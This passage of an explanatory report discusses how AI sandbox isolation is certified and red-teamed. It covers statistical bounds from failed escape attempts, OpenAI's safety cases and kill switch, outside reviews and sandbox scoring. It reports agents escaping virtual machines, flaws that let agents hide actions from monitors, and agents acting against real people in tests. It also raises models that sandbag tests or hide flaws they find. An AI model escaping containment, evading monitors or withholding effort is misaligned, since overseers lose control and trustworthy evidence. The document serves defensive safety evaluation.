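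A higher level means a deeper examination, but not necessarily a safer product. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 under requirements written for well-managed users who were not hostile. Those requirements would be inadequate for a server running an agent that might attack it. Fox-IT, a Dutch company, obtained level 7 for a data diode, which is easier to examine thoroughly because it does only one thing.

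FIPS 140-3 has four levels. A level 2 module has to show signs if someone has tampered with it, and a level 4 module has to detect an intrusion from any direction and erase its keys. A certificate would help a company choose encryption devices for the line between two SL5 sites, but it would not show who holds the keys or whether another cable bypasses the devices. If somebody finds a flaw in a validated module, the operator may have to choose between the certified version with the flaw and a corrected version that is still waiting for its certificate.

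The US cross-domain requirements come closest to testing isolation itself. An office within the NSA sets them under the name "Raise the Bar" and keeps a list of approved devices. It expects the checks on data to be redundant, impossible to bypass and built in independent ways, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. Officials must also approve each installation, because a good device does little to protect a network that has an unguarded link elsewhere.

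### Why there is no certificate for a whole AI cluster

None of the three schemes covers an entire AI cluster, and there appears to be no public certificate for a cluster's isolation. The nearest equivalent is a government authorisation, such as the one that lets Google's disconnected system handle Secret data. An official reviews evidence about the system and accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf. The decision applies to a particular use, so another buyer cannot simply adopt it.

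Building a cluster from certified parts does not certify the cluster as a whole. A server could have a validated encryption module and a level 7 data diode but still be reachable from the office network through its management controller.

Frequent changes also make certification difficult. If a cluster had 200 separately updated components and each changed four times a year, the cluster would change 800 times a year, or more than twice a day. A certificate tied to exact versions would usually be out of date within a day. It would be more practical to certify only the few parts that form the boundary and keep them separate from the software that changes every week, as RAND's design would allow.

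### What failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack a system n times and fail every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

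| Failed attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Average breaches in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 failed attempts to breach the isolation, the testers cannot rule out a breach rate of 1 percent, and at that rate a company running 10,000 agents could have 100 breaches. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. To show that 10,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of passing without a breach, the testers would need about 580,000 failed attempts.

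The security company CrowdStrike states in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of its attacking agents has escaped its intended sandbox. How much this shows depends on the number of serious attempts. If there were 30, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if there were 3,000. CrowdStrike sells security products, so a customer has good reason to ask how many serious attempts there were.

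Attempts by the same model are often not independent. If the model spent 300 runs trying ten ideas 30 times each, and every repetition of an idea was bound to end the same way, the testers would have only ten independent results. The upper bound would be 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

### When the bound lapses

The calculated bound applies only to the attackers tested, and a better attacker can quickly make it obsolete. Ten failures by an earlier model on AISI's simulated company network would have given an upper bound of 26 percent on that model's success rate, but Mythos Preview then succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

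An attacker can also adapt during the test. The formula gives the last attempt the same chance of success as the first, which is wrong if the agents share notes, as OpenAI's agents did through the company's package store. Human testers adapt too. In an update on its work with US and British government testers, OpenAI reported that the US team first judged some flaws unusable and then changed its mind.

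A model may also withhold effort, for example because it recognises the test and waits for a better opportunity. Its success rate in testing is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If it never tries, 300 uneventful runs provide no information about the barrier. If it makes a serious attempt in only 60 of the 300, the testers should count 60 trials, which raises the upper bound from 1 to about 5 percent.

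OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this problem. According to The Indian Express, they advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a run. They also recommend attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints from the training run itself, after a safety analysis. These checkpoints are about as capable as the model that the sandboxes must contain, but they may also share its goals. A checkpoint with the goal of escaping later could find a flaw and leave it out of its report, so the developer should also use human testers and models from other companies.

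### Red teaming in OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

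On 28 September, eight days after an agent questioned a public chatbot, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

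For containment, the guidelines recommend that developers repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure beneath them and the outer network, and fix the weaknesses they find. The guidelines also recommend storing records of the agents' actions in a form nobody can rewrite, which would help investigators establish what a barrier let through even if an agent had reached the files. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

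By 23 October OpenAI had made high-compute red teaming part of the safety cases for its own frontier training and evaluation. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI also says it has reserved substantial computing power for the attacks. A run's approval therefore depends partly on red teaming, at least formally.

The published results are hard to convert into a probability. OpenAI's red team used hundreds of billions of tokens, but that total does not give the number of independent attempts. If the total were 300 billion and each attempt used 100 million, AISI's limit for one run on its simulated network, there would have been 3,000 attempts. If all of them had failed, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.1 percent. But the agents did find escapes from virtual machines and limited routes to the internet, so this bound does not apply.

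OpenAI patched these flaws, and finding them is good evidence that its testers were competent. But testers need to attack the patched system again, especially the parts that changed. A containment case would also be easier to trust if OpenAI stated in advance which result would stop a run. Otherwise it can interpret any result in its favor, by citing failed attacks as evidence of safety and successful ones as evidence that its testing works.

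In November OpenAI linked the safety cases to the systems that run its models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved case. Each time a job requests output from a model, a service called Control Room checks whether the job may continue. If staff or a monitor orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the models.

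OpenAI's kill switch would have helped in September, when a run continued for hours after the alert. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results. The service also requires an approved case, but checking that one exists is easier than checking whether it is sound.

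### Who checks the developer

Under the September guidelines, a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run, according to IT之家. The guidelines also make research managers answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Company bodies may also review the decisions. In November OpenAI named two such bodies, its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

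All these people belong to the organisation that wants the run to go ahead. Their work is necessary because they know the system better than anyone outside, but an early outside review suggests that it is not enough. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Another could have let coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

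Two outside reviewers found these flaws in three weeks, so OpenAI's own staff had probably not looked hard enough. But the review covered the monitoring as of 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

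On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will send a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the July review.

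Apollo's work will fill only part of the gap in evidence about containment. Apollo plans to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether models do so in tests or inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These assessments don't directly test whether a sandbox or a network boundary would hold.

Outside testers also have to secure their own systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people in its July tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluations around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has the advantage of selling nothing to the companies it tests, although it depends on them for access to unreleased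 models.

Common rules might make results from outside testers easier to compare. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could require testers to publish how many serious attempts they made to break containment, and to repeat those attempts after each fix. But a body set up by the developers would not fully answer the objection that they are judging themselves.

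### Scoring sandboxes on a common scale

Customers who choose a sandbox from a catalogue rarely have any test results. In March 2026 a developer who writes as georgebuilds published a scoring system for sandboxes, which *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* describes as open to contributions. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, passwords and keys, control of the agent's actions, and logging. None of the 26 products scored so far covers all seven. It is unclear whether georgebuilds has a stake in any of them.

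TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains the scale for rating each layer's strength. A layer scores 0 if it enforces nothing and 1 if it is a rule that the agent can ignore. It scores 2 if it is software that the agent cannot bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure, and 3 if it is a kernel restriction that nobody can reverse once it applies. It scores 4 if the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, for example because the sandbox has no network device.

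The chief executive of Coder wrote the article. His company sells development environments to companies that use AI agents, so he benefits if customers worry about badly built sandboxes. He could not score most of the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, because OpenAI had disclosed too little, but he gave its network boundary a 2.

That score shows a problem with the scale. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if the file, network and password layers each score at least 2, so a network boundary like the one that failed at OpenAI could pass. The scale also gives small virtual machines a 4 for separation, although OpenAI's red team escaped from several kinds of them. A score describes how a barrier works, which helps in comparing products, but it doesn't measure how often attackers get through.

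Most of the 26 scores come from the products' documentation, so they are closer to design arguments than to test results. The taxonomy includes a probe that customers can run in their own sandboxes, and the security firm ControlPlane released a similar tool, *sandbox-probe*. ControlPlane also has a commercial interest, since it sells security testing and OpenAI has been a customer. Even so, a customer who runs either tool learns something about the actual machine.

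The TechRadar article identifies two omissions in its own taxonomy. The taxonomy has no score for stopping an agent after it escapes, and its logging score does not reflect how soon a person sees an alert.

### An evidence file for one server

Suppose a company keeps one DGX B300 in a locked room and runs an agent on it. A single data cable leads to a second computer, which checks every message. The company's evidence file might look like this:

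| Entry | Specimen contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 March to 31 May, nobody outside the room can exchange data with the server except as plain text through the checking computer |
| Inventory of links | Thirteen of the 14 network ports are empty and sealed, including the management controller's. The other leads to the checking computer, whose own connections are also listed. The file also covers USB ports, drives, power cables, wireless parts and the six people with keys |
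| Attestation records | A signed report from every start, the challenge it answered and the values that staff expected, all in storage that nobody can rewrite |
| Test logs | Three models and a human team had the source code and network plan. Two attempts succeeded in January. After the repair, 3,000 more runs included 2,400 serious attempts, and all failed |
| Independent inspection | An outside inspector arrived unannounced, opened the server, traced each cable and tried to reach the internet. Her report lists everything the company refused to show her |

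If the 2,400 failed breach attempts were independent, they give an upper bound of 0.125 percent on the breach rate. At that rate, the company would average half a breach if it plans 400 agent runs before the end of May. It may accept this risk for an agent that drafts reports, but it should probably run many more tests before giving the server anything that would be disastrous to lose.

The file also needs conditions that void the claim:

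- Somebody breaks a seal, adds a device or changes a cable.
- Staff update the firmware, the checking program or the network rules.
- A manufacturer withdraws a certificate, or researchers publish a flaw in a listed part.
- The company installs a model, or learns of an attacker, more capable than those in the tests.
- An agent tries to get out, even if the barrier stops it.
- The company exceeds 400 runs, or 31 May passes.

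The attempted escape is on the list because it shows that the agent will try to escape, which the company may not have assumed when it set the limit of 400 runs. After any of these events, staff should treat the server as connected until someone repeats the relevant checks. A broken seal may need only another inspection, but a more capable model requires a new round of attacks.
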